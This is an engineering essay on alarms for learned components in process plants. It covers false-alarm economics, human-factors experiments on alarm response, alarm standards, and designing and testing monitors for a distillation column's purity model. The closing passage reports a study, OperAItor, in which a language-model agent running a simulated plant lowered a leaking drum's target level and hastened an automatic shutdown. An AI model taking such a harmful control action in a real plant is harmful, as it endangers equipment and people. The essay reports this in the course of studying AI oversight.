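Failures in RESCUE did little harm. A missed failure wasted some time and required the same reset as a false alarm, and nothing broke. The researchers chose how much weight to give time relative to resets instead of measuring it, but the gripper monitor still lost when they counted the time for a successful run as anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5 resets.

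Suppose each failure also causes damage equivalent to *D* resets unless the system stops the run in time, and a share *q* of the alarms on failures come early enough to prevent it. The saving per detected failure is now *cm* + *qD*. The loss from each false alarm also rises by *Dp*/(1 − *p*), because the new attempt may fail and cause damage. The table gives the break-even false-alarm rate for the gripper monitor with its other figures unchanged.

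| Damage per failure, in resets | Every alarm in time | One alarm in five in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 11% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 50% | 10% |
| 100 | 82% | 16% |

At the monitor's actual false-alarm rate of 7.25%, acting on alarms would be worthwhile once the damage exceeded about 0.6 resets if every alarm came in time, or about five resets if one in five did. As the damage grows, the break-even rate approaches *qd*, the share of failures that the monitor detects in time. Raising alarms earlier then helps more than reducing false alarms.

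No operator took part in any of these trials. RESCUE assumes that the system resets the robot as soon as the alarm sounds. If a person needed another 40 steps to respond, the break-even rate without damage would fall from 1.0% to about 0.5%.

At the column, the operator responds to an alarm by diverting the product and sending a sample to the laboratory, without restarting the process. If a false alarm costs *F* and a correct one saves *S*, responding is worthwhile when the alarm's positive predictive value is above *F*/(*F* + *S*). If catching an error saves 200 times the cost of a false alarm, that threshold is about 0.5%. The monitor in the earlier worked example has a positive predictive value of 0.9%, so responding to its alarms would be worthwhile. But the calculation assumes that the operator responds to every alarm, and that monitor's false alarms alone would take up more than half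 of the operator's alarm budget.

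## Experiments on how people respond to false alarms and to silence

The calculation that responding to the column's alarms would be worthwhile assumed that the operator responds to every one. Researchers have used simulators and computer tasks to test how people respond to alarms. They have also tested whether people notice a failure when no alarm sounds, which matters because an operator who reliably noticed wrong estimates would have little need for a monitor.

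### Steering faults without a warning

Most experiments on unannounced failures use driving simulators. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, asked 20 staff and students at the University of Leeds to supervise a simulated car driving itself around a bend at 18 mph. In every trial the car began to steer slightly wrong and drift towards the edge of the road, without any signal. The participants had to notice and take over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. Each completed 192 trials. The worst fault would have taken the car off the road in 2.2 seconds, and the mildest in almost 20.

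The drivers nearly always coped, and the car left the road only nine times. But they reacted more slowly to gentle faults. If *F* is the number of seconds before the car would leave the road, the average result was:

seconds left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36*F*

A typical driver took over after 1.1 seconds when 2.2 seconds were available, and after 5.8 seconds when 9.5 were available. The gentler fault left a wider safety margin but went uncorrected for longer.

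In half the trials, participants also had to listen for certain letters in a stream of spoken letters. This delayed the takeover by about 0.2 seconds and made the first steering correction about 12% smaller. Mole and colleagues then used their results to simulate other drivers. They predicted that, with two seconds available, the car would leave the road in 1.3% of failures with an attentive driver and 4.4% with a distracted one. They also predicted that if the car stopped turning on a typical British rural or motorway bend and the driver reacted one second later than in the experiment, it would leave the road more than 75% of the time.

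A delay of that size is plausible because the participants knew a fault was coming in every trial. Earlier research on takeover requests suggests that drivers who don't expect one respond about a second later. A plant operator may go months without seeing a model fail.

Louw, Kuo and Romano (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, studied a more demanding distraction, a visual task unrelated to driving. Their 30 drivers each experienced 12 silent failures and eventually noticed all of them. While doing the task, they took longer to respond and left their lane significantly more often.

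Alambeigi and McDonald (2023), in *A Bayesian Regression Analysis of the Effects of Alert Presence*, compared silent failures with failures that came with an alert. Without the alert, drivers took only slightly longer to take over, but they came closer to a collision and accelerated or braked harder afterwards. Measuring only reaction time would have missed most of the alert's benefit.

### Showing drivers what the car has detected

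Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested whether a display could help drivers notice silent failures. They put 48 drivers in a simulator. On the view of the road, the display overlaid boxes around the objects the car had detected for one group, the car's planned path for another, both for a third and neither for a fourth. Each driver encountered six hazards that the car missed, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The only clue on the display was a missing box or a path that ran through the hazard.

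Drivers failed to take over in 32 of the 218 events analysed, or about 15%. The displays had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Drivers who reported better awareness of the situation took over more often, and the displays raised reported awareness, so Wang and colleagues infer that the displays helped indirectly. However, drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had ended. The study was also small, with 12 drivers for each display. The researchers calculated that it had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

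Showing the planned path clearly raised drivers' trust in the system. Drivers who saw it rated their trust 16 points higher than drivers with no display, and those who saw both the path and the boxes rated it 21 points higher. The average rating was 46. Drivers gave these ratings after failures, so the path made them trust a failing system more without clearly helping them catch its mistakes.

A display of this kind has a common-mode weakness, because it depends on the same perception software that missed the hazard.

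### Noticing that an aid has become less reliable

A driver can see the car drift, but when a model gradually gets worse, its operator may see only a few more wrong answers among many right ones. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment on this problem that members of the same team had published earlier that year.

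Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. They first learned how reliable the aid was (75% or 90%) in training, which usually lasted 60 trials. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or fell by five or ten percentage points, without any announcement. Participants checked each of the aid's answers and pressed a button when they first believed its reliability had dropped. Everyone completed 12 versions of the task, which also differed in whether the aid's errors were false alarms or misses.

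The original analysis found that people reported larger falls sooner and more accurately. When the aid had started at 90%, their reports came later but were more accurate. The reanalysis fitted curves to the chance that someone had pressed the button by a given trial. The table gives this chance for a typical participant, calculated from those curves.

| Initial reliability | Fall in reliability | After 20 trials | After 60 trials | After 100 trials |
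|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | None | 2% | 14% | 31% |
| 75% | 5 points | 5% | 40% | 68% |
| 75% | 10 points | 14% | 73% | 91% |
| 90% | None | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 90% | 5 points | 3% | 28% | 55% |
| 90% | 10 points | 14% | 79% | 94% |

When reliability falls from 90% to 85%, the aid makes 50% more errors. After 100 trials, a typical participant still had a 45% chance of not having reported the fall. With the 75% reliable aid, people reported a five-point fall more often, but in nearly a third of cases they also reported a fall that had not happened.

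Tan and colleagues summarize each curve by the size of the fall that half the participants would report. After 100 trials, that size was 2.5 points for the 75% aid and 4.6 points for the 90% aid. The false reports suggest that part of this difference arose because participants using the 75% aid were more willing to press the button, not because they were better at detecting a fall.

People also differed widely in how readily they pressed the button. When the 75% aid had not changed, someone one standard deviation above average in this tendency would have pressed it in 75% of cases, and someone one standard deviation below average in 6%, so two operators on successive shifts could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

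Human error only partly explains why participants missed drops in the aid's reliability. An aid that is 90% reliable makes about ten errors in 100 trials, and one that is 85% reliable makes about 15. If errors occur at random, either count can easily vary by three, so even someone who counted an aid's errors carefully would sometimes misjudge its reliability. Participants also had an easier task than an operator does, because they expected a possible drop and could check every answer.

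Larger changes are easier to notice. Schuler's dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), describes an experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues in which an aid for classifying vessels was 95% reliable at some times and 55% at others. People used it less after its reliability fell. But an aid can do harm before anyone notices a problem. In *Automated decision aids*, Loft (2023) found that people doing an air traffic task made more errors when an aid gave them a wrong answer than when they had no aid.

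### Compliance and reliance

Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means trusting that all is well when it is silent. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance (the cry-wolf effect), while missed events should mainly reduce reliance.

Compliance and reliance are not fully separate. Schuler describes an experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which one alarm system's only errors were false alarms and another's were misses. Both systems were 60% reliable. The misses reduced only reliance, but the false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. People with the false-alarm system also did worse at a second task, keeping a moving target centred, than people with no alarm system.

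People seem to react more strongly to misses than to false alarms. In a study by Gérard and Manzey, compliance without checking fell by roughly 25% when the share of alarms that were correct (the positive predictive value) dropped from 90% to 70%. A drop from 98% to 93% in the share of silences that were correct reduced reliance on silence by about the same amount.

This should make people cautious about trusting silence, but only if they learn about the misses. Participants in experiments often get feedback within seconds. The column's operator may not learn of a missed error until the next laboratory result, and may never learn of one that occurs between samples, so nothing would reduce unjustified reliance on the monitor.

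In a synthesis that Schuler also describes, Wickens and Dixon used 20 studies to examine how reliable an aid must be to help at all. They compared people's performance with and without an aid in 35 sets of results. The aid's reliability explained 41% of the variation. The break-even reliability was about 0.70, below which people did worse with the aid than without it.

The 0.70 figure is not a suitable target for the column's monitor. Reliability in these studies usually means the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct. The events people look for in laboratory tasks are common, so a highly reliable aid usually has a reasonably high PPV too. The monitor in the earlier worked example is correct about 99% of the time, but its PPV is only 0.9%.

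### When people ignore alarms

Schuler also describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues that tested the cry-wolf effect directly. In total, 256 participants supervised a simulated chemical plant while doing other tasks. The alarm system stayed equally good at telling faults from normal operation, but the researchers varied how often faults occurred, so the PPV ranged from 10% to 90%.

In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was correct. When half the alarms or fewer were correct, most participants left a substantial number unanswered. Some ignored at least 90% of them, which no one did when more than half were correct.

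In the second experiment, participants could look up data showing whether each alarm was real, and they ignored far fewer alarms. The improvement persisted in the third experiment, where checking took more effort. In the fourth, the researchers made the other tasks more demanding, and participants began to ignore alarms again. Operators face the same kind of pressure during an alarm flood, so the option to check may help them least during the worst plant disturbances.

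Schuler combined results from 22 studies and found that people's responses to alarms changed steadily with positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, with no sudden change at any particular PPV. For every ten-point rise in PPV, the share of alarms that people acted on without checking rose by about seven points. The share they checked first fell by about five points, although only three studies provided data on checking.

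In one of Schuler's own experiments, 125 students acted as drone operators. In each of 100 ten-second trials, they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred while an automated aid reported whether a threat was present. They could switch to a set of images to check, but couldn't see the circle while they did. The table compares their responses to alarms in the first and last 25 trials.

| Share of alarms that were correct | Acted without checking | Ignored without checking | Checked |
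|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 26% → 6% | 8% → 36% | 66% → 59% |
| 33% | 32% → 18% | 5% → 28% | 63% → 54% |
| 46% | 15% → 29% | 0% → 5% | 85% → 65% |
| 57% | 30% → 53% | 5% → 7% | 65% → 40% |
| 67% | 34% → 54% | 2% → 2% | 65% → 44% |

Nobody told the students how reliable the alarms were, but within 100 trials those with the least reliable alarms were ignoring more than a third of the alarms. Students with the two most reliable sets increasingly acted without checking, which saves time but risks acting on false alarms.

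Ignoring unreliable alarms was a sensible way to play. A correct decision about a threat earned up to *V* = 5 points, and checking cost an average of *c* = 3.97 points on the joystick task. For an alarm, the expected scores were therefore:

- act without checking: *V* × PPV
- ignore: *V* × (1 − PPV)
- check: *V* − *c*

Checking earned about one point, while the better choice between ignoring the alarm and acting on it always earned at least 2.5. The best strategy was to ignore every alarm when fewer than half were correct and to act on every alarm when more than half were. The students who learned to ignore alarms improved their scores, and many of the others checked more often than the scoring justified.

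The experiment shows how quickly people adjust to what they experience, but it can't show that operators would ignore alarms about serious hazards. A missed error in a plant may do far more harm than a missed point in a game, so responding can be worthwhile even when fewer than 1% of alarms are real, as in the earlier calculation for the column.

### When people have to answer every alarm

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested people whose only task was to judge each alarm. Participants, many of them students, played junior security analysts and decided whether to pass each alarm to a senior analyst. Each alarm concerned a user who had logged in from two distant cities within a short time, such as Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. A false alarm might come from a private network that disguised the user's location.

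The analysis covered 51 people. One group saw 25 real and 25 false alarms, and the other saw 7 real and 43 false. The study's "false-alarm rates" of 50% and 86% are shares of all alarms, so the PPVs were 50% and 14%.

| Result | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms passed on, median | 83% | 86% |
| Real alarms passed on, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Share of passed-on alarms that were real, median | 80% | 33% |
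| All decisions that were correct, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The difference in real alarms passed on was not statistically significant. With only seven real alarms, one mistake changed a person's score by 14 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline.

The share of passed-on alarms that were real was much lower in the second group, mostly because a smaller share of the alarms it received were real, rather than because its members had worse judgement. If the first group had judged the second group's alarms with the same skill it showed on its own, it would have passed on about 5.5 of the seven real alarms and about 8.4 of the 43 false ones, so about 40% of the alarms it passed on would have been real. The second group's mean was 42%, and its members were correct about as often overall as the first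 group's.

The extra time is better evidence that false alarms burden people. People in the second group spent an average of 21.4 seconds on each alarm, compared with 15.6 seconds in the first, perhaps because they had seen too few real alarms to learn what one looked like. False alarms may therefore take up more of an operator's time than their number alone suggests.

### Balancing missed errors against false alarms

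A sensitive monitor can catch silent errors that people would miss, but it also produces more false alarms, which people learn to ignore. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe compared two monitor settings with student pilots, who kept a cursor inside a target while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles.

The warning system made about 20 errors for every 80 aircraft. It was set to produce ten misses and ten false alarms in the first experiment, and four misses and 16 false alarms in the second, which used 12 new pilots. The pilots in the second experiment distinguished conflicts from safe passes much better, with a sensitivity score of 3.38 compared with 1.89, where zero means guessing. Their tracking error was also 11% lower, probably because they could trust the system's silence and look at the traffic display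 less often. In some conditions, however, they took about a second longer to respond to a conflict.

This result supports setting alarms to favour false alarms over misses, within limits. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the large gain in accuracy, and they tested the two settings on different pilots. About 70% of the alarms in the second experiment were still correct, and they warned against applying the result to systems where well under half of alarms are correct.

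The column's monitor would be such a system. In the earlier calculations, a sensitive setting detected 95% of errors with a PPV of 0.9%, and a strict setting detected 58% with a PPV of about 41%. If operators responded to every alarm at the strict setting but ignored more than 39% of alarms at the sensitive one, real and false alike, the sensitive setting would catch fewer errors. Schuler's students ignored 36% of alarms when 18% were correct. When only 0.9% are correct, operators with no easy way to check them might well ignore more than 39%, and the strict setting would then catch more errors.

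An easy check could change this, but it has to be independent of the model. In Schuler's experiment the images always showed the truth. At the column, an operator who checked a correct alarm against the temperatures, pressures and flows would find them normal and could reasonably dismiss it. The alarm display should direct the operator to the online analyser or, if there isn't one, to a laboratory sample. A sample takes much longer than looking at an image, and these experiments don't show whether people would still check when the answer takes an hour.

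Improving the monitor may also help less than engineers expect. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 people made decisions with or without a diagnostic aid. They always did worse than they could have by making the best use of the aid, and the shortfall was greatest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

### Graded alarms

A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, indicates how likely a real problem is instead of only sounding or staying silent. A sensitive monitor could use one to report even unlikely problems, but less urgently than likely ones. The Stanford haemorrhage monitor, for example, could set the alarm level by the number of networks that disagree with the detector.

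The evidence that graded alarms help is mixed. Schuler describes an early experiment by Sorkin and colleagues that compared a four-level alarm with an ordinary one. The graded alarm helped only when the participants' other task was difficult. The experiment had only six participants, although they completed about 8,000 trials. In a later radar experiment by Fletcher and colleagues, a graded display changed how readily people reported a target but did not make them better at distinguishing targets.

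Wickens and Colcombe also tested a three-level alarm in both experiments. Pilots saw red or heard "conflict" for a probable conflict, and saw amber or heard "traffic" for a borderline case. The researchers expected the middle level to help pilots divide their attention, but found no general benefit. In the first experiment, tracking error was about 7% higher with the three-level alarm. In the second, the visual version of the three-level alarm slowed responses when tracking was difficult.

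One possible reason is that the middle level covered the cases that were hardest to judge. An amber signal indicated low confidence, but pilots still had to work out the answer themselves. A graded alarm at the column would have the same problem unless the operator had a different response for each level, such as sending a sample at the lower level and diverting the product at the higher one. The grades also depend on the monitor's confidence, which can be misleading when the monitor shares the model's error.

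A simpler approach is to tell operators how often past alarms have been correct. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2009) with a device for identifying friendly soldiers, people who knew the relevant predictive value relied on the device more appropriately. In an experiment by Bagheri and Jamieson, people learned how often the system detected real events and how often it correctly stayed silent, but they did not perform better. An operator would still have to calculate the predictive value from those two rates and the frequency of errors.

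Few people can do that calculation unaided. Schuler cites a study by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which 48 physicians estimated the chance that a patient with a positive test had a disease. They were right in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts of patients. An operator may likewise find "four of the last ten alarms were real" more useful than a detection rate of 58%. But when errors are as rare as those at the column, a plant could take years to collect reliable counts.

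### Students, short sessions and frequent errors

Most of the participants in these experiments were students or other volunteers, not plant operators. *Managing the unexpected* came closer to control-room conditions by simulating a formaldehyde plant, including a scenario with an alarm flood, but most of its 92 participants were master's students in chemical engineering. Experienced operators know their plant better and may recognize a false alarm sooner, but years of nuisance alarms may also have made them more likely to ignore an alarm.

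The sessions were short. The security task took less than an hour, and Wickens and Colcombe's pilots took part for three hours. Operators work with the same alarms for years, which gives them more time to learn which ones deserve attention and to lose interest.

The frequency of errors is the hardest difference to remove. In Schuler's experiment, threats appeared in 10% to 50% of trials, and about half the aircraft in the pilots' task were on a conflicting course. The purity model in the worked example is wrong once in 10,000 estimates. An hour-long session would include 360 estimates and, at that error rate, have less than a 4% chance of containing an error. Researchers therefore have to make errors far more common to measure how people respond to them.

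Sawyer and Hancock, cited in the intrusion-detection study, found that people became worse at spotting malicious emails as such emails became rarer. The effect appeared only when about 99% of the messages were harmless, a level that none of the alarm experiments described here reached. If the same happens in control rooms, the alarm experiments underestimate how often an operator would overlook a real alarm.

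Training may offset some of this. In an experiment by Dutt and colleagues, also cited in the intrusion-detection study, one group trained on security alarms of which 52% were real and another on alarms of which 12% were real. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real. The first group caught more of the real attacks and raised fewer false alarms. Operators could practise on a simulator where the purity model fails often, although the experiment did not test how long the benefit would last once they returned to a plant where the model rarely fails.

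## Applying alarm standards and official guidance to learned components

Engineers who install a learned component must decide which warnings the operator will see. Few experiments with experienced plant operators can guide them, so they rely mostly on standards and official guidance, which record what experts agree on.

IEC says its technical decisions express, "as nearly as possible, an international consensus of opinion", and national committees vote on each standard before publication. This consensus is good evidence about problems that many plants have had many times, such as chattering alarms. It is weaker evidence for exact numbers, because a committee can agree on a limit that nobody has tested. It is weakest on new subjects such as alarms about learned components, because few committee members can have had much experience of them.

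Standards still matter to regulators. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lists the British version of IEC 62682 as relevant good practice, so a British plant that ignores the standard should expect the regulator to ask why.

### The 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control

The official document closest to the subject is the guidance that CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies published on 3 December 2025. It is voluntary and covers AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. It credits contributions from BP, five technology and cybersecurity companies, and unnamed Australian infrastructure organizations, and it lists no alarm standard among its further resources. It is therefore probably more reliable on cybersecurity than on control-room alarms.

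The agencies list alarm errors in their table of risks and warn that these errors can cause unnecessary downtime or safety incidents. They also warn that the extra mental load distracts operators and may lead to further mistakes. They offer no measurements, but the security experiment described earlier supports part of the warning, since people spent longer on each alarm when more alarms were false.

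In a fictional business case for an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, the agencies say that erroneous alarms should be "rare". The main text gives no numerical limit, although the example has numerical targets for downtime, maintenance costs and network bandwidth. Engineers can set a limit themselves by combining the base-rate comparison that the agencies ask for with the process industries' alarm-load benchmarks, as in the earlier calculation for twenty monitors.

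The agencies also advise owners to set thresholds for reverting to a non-AI system, for example when the AI system's outputs fall below performance and safety requirements. With a silent inference error, the purity estimate at the distillation column stays at 99.5%, so no threshold on the estimate alone would trigger the change. The agencies' example of monitoring, which looks for outliers in the AI system's predictions, would also miss the error because 99.5% is a normal value. They also recommend checking AI outputs against alternative sensors, which would help at the column if the sensor measured benzene directly.

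### Alarm standards and AI standards cover different halves of the problem

No clause heading in IEC 62682 refers to errors in a model. One clause covers model-based alarming, which uses models to produce alarms about the plant. ISA's *Enhanced and Advanced Alarm Methods* (2012) is more relevant because it mentions "virtual sensors", models that estimate process values while the plant runs. It treats them as ordinary calculations within basic alarm design. The purity model is a virtual sensor, so an engineer who followed this approach would put a low-purity alarm on its estimate, and that alarm does not sound when the feed contains cyclohexane.

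An alarm about a wrong estimate can still meet the definition of an alarm. IEC says an alarm system's main function is to notify operators of abnormal process conditions or equipment malfunctions, and impure benzene flowing into a product tank is an abnormal process condition. The alarm text should therefore refer to the plant. "Purity may be low: divert product" fits the definition better than "model confidence low", and it tells the operator what to do.

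Recent work on alarm standards has mostly concerned matters other than learned components. ISA reported that a new working group might consider AI, but as a way to improve alarm systems. According to PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024), the fourth edition of the EEMUA guide aligned its terms with the standards and added material on remote sites.

Documents on AI safety deal with model errors more directly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) has clauses on drift, on detecting when to switch away from an AI component, and on supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits. These are mainly automatic protections, and no clause heading mentions operator alarms. The document is a technical report, so it sets no requirements.

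ISO and IEC are preparing a series of technical specifications on the same subject. According to BSI, the British standards body, their scope includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. The comment period for a draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers the risk from "output insufficiencies" in a vehicle's AI, a term broad enough to include silent errors. A draft included a section on metrics and threshold design. All About Industries' *Creating trust in AI-driven vehicles* reports that the document requires safety monitoring throughout a vehicle's life, using field data, anomaly detection and software updates. Such monitoring is closer to an alert for the manufacturer's engineers than an alarm for the driver.

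The 2025 guidance says that current AI standards mostly suit ordinary computing, not industrial control. An engineer at the column therefore has to apply the alarm lifecycle to errors it was probably not written for.

### Rationalizing three monitors for the purity model

The lifecycle begins with the site's alarm philosophy, a document that Sands thinks should run to eight to ten pages. For learned components, it should also state how much of the alarm load may come from their monitors and who may take a model out of service. In the next step, identification, the engineers look for model errors that would matter and work out how soon they would matter.

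Suppose the product tank holds 100 tonnes of benzene at 99.5% purity and the column adds 50 tonnes an hour. If the true purity of the new product drops to 98.0%, the tank falls below its 99.0% limit after an hour. If the tank held 1,000 tonnes, this would take ten hours and an engineer might have time to deal with it. The same model error can therefore call for an alarm at one plant and an alert at another.

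According to ISA, rationalization then establishes each candidate's setpoint, consequence, operator action, priority and class. The three candidates here are a benzene balance, a simple shadow model that calculates purity from temperature and pressure, and an ensemble of five networks trained on the same records as the live model. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| | Mass balance | Simple shadow model | Ensemble disagreement |
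|---|---|---|---|
| Likely cause | New substance in the feed, or a faulty meter | Failed update or software fault in the live model | Unfamiliar conditions, often harmless |
| Consequence | Impure benzene in the tank | Controller acts on a badly wrong estimate | Uncertain |
| Operator action | Divert product, switch to manual, send a sample | None at first | None |
| Time available | About an hour | Minutes | Days |
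| Priority | Low | None, unless the fallback fails | None |
| Setpoint | Calculated outflow 0.6 tonnes an hour above inflow | Difference of 2 percentage points | Daily spread higher than on 99% of past days |
| Delay | Two ten-minute averages in a row | Three estimates in a row | One day |
| During start-up | Off, with the model out of use | Off, with the controller already on temperature | Left out of the daily figure |
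| Result | Alarm | Automatic fallback | Alert to the process engineer |

The mass balance becomes the alarm because it has a clear operator response and is the only one of the three likely to detect the cyclohexane error. Its priority is low because the likely harm is a tank of substandard product. *OperAItor*, the study of AI agents in a simulated chemical plant, similarly assigned priority 1 or 2 to process alarms and 3 to product quality.

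The shadow model triggers an automatic fallback because the first response is always the same and has to be fast. If a faulty update made the live model output 90% purity, the controller would start correcting a problem that did not exist. The 2025 guidance urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The control system should therefore return the column to temperature control automatically. The process engineer receives an alert, and the operator receives an alarm only if the switch fails or temperature control cannot hold the column for long.

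A fallback has to suit the fault. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. At the column, falling back to temperature control is reasonable after a software fault but a poor response to cyclohexane, because cyclohexane makes the temperature misleading.

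Ensemble disagreement fails rationalization as an alarm because nobody can say what the operator should do about it. exida rejects alarms that are meant for someone other than the operator or whose action is not urgent, and both grounds apply here. The networks would also probably predict about the same wrong purity, since none was trained on data that included cyclohexane.

The best protection against the change of supplier may be a prompt to the operator to send an extra sample to the laboratory as soon as the new feed reaches the column. The control system can issue this prompt because the plant's staff know when the feed will arrive. This requires one extra sample per change of feed and adds no false alarms.

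### A setpoint for a model error

The limit for a low-purity alarm comes from the product specification. A model has no comparable point at which it becomes wrong, so the engineers can start from the error the plant can tolerate. The column runs at an estimated purity of 99.5% and the limit is 99.0%, so the plant can tolerate an overestimate of half a percentage point. At a flow of 50 tonnes an hour, that overestimate adds 0.25 tonnes an hour to the calculated outflow.

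Measurement noise may prevent the engineers from using such a low limit. Suppose they remove the meters' constant errors by comparing the balance with past weeks, and the ten-minute averages still have a standard deviation of 0.2 tonnes an hour.

| Limit, in tonnes an hour | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15 a day |
| 0.6 | One every five days |
| 0.6, two averages in a row | One in ten years |

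The last figure assumes that successive averages are independent. Meter noise often persists, so the true rate will lie between one in five days and one in ten years. To find it, the engineers have to count false alarms on recorded data. ISA's *Basic Alarm Design* (2024) gives guidance on choosing deadbands and delays, but ISA cautions that following this guidance will not necessarily prevent problems.

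The higher limit and the delay also reduce what the alarm can detect. The cyclohexane error of 1.5 points adds 0.75 tonnes an hour to the calculated outflow. With independent noise, the alarm would sound within 50 minutes in about 92% of such cases, which leaves the operator at least ten minutes to divert the product. But an overestimate of half a point, enough to bring the product down to its limit, would exceed the setpoint in only 4% of checks. The engineers would have to use daily averages and laboratory results to look for errors of that size.

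Statistical limits are another option. OperAItor's monitor for plant faults has two measures of how unusual the readings are, each with a limit no lower than the 99th percentile of normal data. The monitor confirms a fault after three high samples in a row. A percentile is easy to calculate even when a measure has no natural limit, but it shows only how unusual a value is, not how much harm it could do.

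The balance works only when the column runs steadily. A column that is filling takes in more benzene than it releases, which could hide an overestimate, so the suppression logic turns off the alarm when the column is unsteady. But a new feed can disturb the column just as it makes the model wrong, so this logic might turn off the alarm when it is needed. The engineers can limit each suppression to a set time, and the extra laboratory sample provides a check while the alarm is off.

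### Testing an alarm for a wrong estimate

Sands said that putting an alarm into service is mostly training with some testing, while a safety system needs mostly testing (Control Global). An alarm for model errors probably needs more testing than an ordinary one. A technician can test a tank's high-level alarm by simulating a high signal and be fairly sure what the alarm will do when the tank really fills, but it is much harder to predict which errors a model will make.

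Engineers can still do the simple test of adding 1.5 points to the purity estimate in a copy of the control system and checking that the alarm sounds and shows the right instructions. This doesn't show whether the alarm would catch the errors the model makes in use. To test that, they need recorded errors or a detailed simulation of the column with various impurities in the feed. Even if the alarm caught ten out of ten realistic errors, they could say with 95% confidence only that it catches at least 74% of errors of that kind.

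The 2025 guidance recommends testing AI first on separate systems, then on more realistic equipment, and only then in the working plant. IEC 62682 also sets requirements for periodic alarm tests. The engineers should keep their set of realistic errors and rerun it during these tests, because a replaced flow meter or a changed averaging period can weaken the alarm without disabling it.

### Responding before anyone can confirm the error

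When the balance alarm sounds, the operator sees a purity of 99.5% and normal temperatures. With an ordinary alarm, a second instrument often confirms the problem. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI outputs with other sensors or their own senses, but a little cyclohexane in benzene can't be detected with a thermometer or by smell. Unless the plant has an online analyser, the operator has to wait for a laboratory result to confirm the problem.

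The operator can act first and confirm afterwards because sending the product to a holding tank is quick and easy to reverse. If the laboratory finds that the benzene is pure enough, the plant can pump it into the product tank with little loss. If the only option were to shut down the column, the operator would need stronger evidence first, and the alarm would need a higher limit.

The operator also needs the authority to act. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that human intervention offers limited protection when operators lack information, time or authority. An operator who has to find a manager before diverting the product could easily use up the ten minutes, so the alarm philosophy should give operators that authority in advance.

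If the laboratory confirms the error, the model may stay wrong for weeks, and the alarm may stay active as long. The plant should then take the model out of service and control purity from more frequent laboratory samples, with a wider margin. As long as nothing uses the estimate, the control system can suppress the stale balance alarm without hiding a current danger.

The main performance measures in IEC 62682 cover only alarms that sounded, so the engineers also have to look for missed errors in the laboratory results. They should also track the positive predictive value. If false alarms came once a month and real errors once every 417 days, as in an earlier example, the alarm would add almost nothing to the operator's workload, but only about one alarm in 16 would be real. Operators should know this figure and why diverting the product is still worthwhile, or they may start to ignore the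 alarm.

### Each retraining is a change to the alarm

A plant could easily leave a retrained purity model out of the management-of-change stage of ISA-18.2, because the model is not an alarm. But the retrained model will make different errors, and the balance may catch fewer of them, as happened with the monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' driving simulations. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the general rule that evidence from one configuration cannot be presumed valid after a material change.

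A plant that retrains its model every week would need 52 reviews a year, and reviewers might soon approve the changes without reading them. The plant could instead approve the retraining procedure once. Engineers would agree in advance on the test records, how to recalculate each monitor's limits and the results a new model must achieve. A model that passes could then go into service with a short record of the change. A new type of sensor, input or feed would still require a full review.

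Fixed test records contain only errors that the engineers already know about. The engineers should therefore add each new error the laboratory finds to these records, and keep the previous model running as a second shadow model for a while after the change.

The plant also has to know when a model has changed. Some industrial equipment now comes with built-in AI, and a supplier may update it remotely. The agencies advise owners to negotiate contracts that require suppliers to give details of the AI features and let the operator turn them off. They also want suppliers to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice. A contract should also require notice of every model update, because without it the plant cannot test its monitors against the new version.

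The periodic audit can then check whether people followed the procedure and whether the alerts are useful. If the process engineer has not acted on an ensemble alert for a year, the plant should change the alert's limit or remove the alert.

### Alarms for an AI operator

The purity model only estimates a number, but an AI system that operates a plant can also misdiagnose a fault or choose a harmful action. OperAItor tested language-model agents on a simulated reactor and distillation column. The agents could change setpoints and the production rate, start spare pumps and operate some auxiliary equipment, but they could not override the plant's 11 automatic safety functions. This restriction is consistent with the 2025 guidance, which advises that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants.

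The simulated plant has 22 alarms for pressure, temperature and liquid levels in the equipment, product quality and failed pumps, but none for errors by the agent. In one test, a drum that collects condensed liquid began to leak. The agent lowered the drum's target level, so the plant withdrew liquid even faster. The control system accepted this command as valid, and the plant shut down automatically about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when no agent intervened. A low-level alarm could have warned of the falling level, but it would not have shown that the agent's command was part of the cause.

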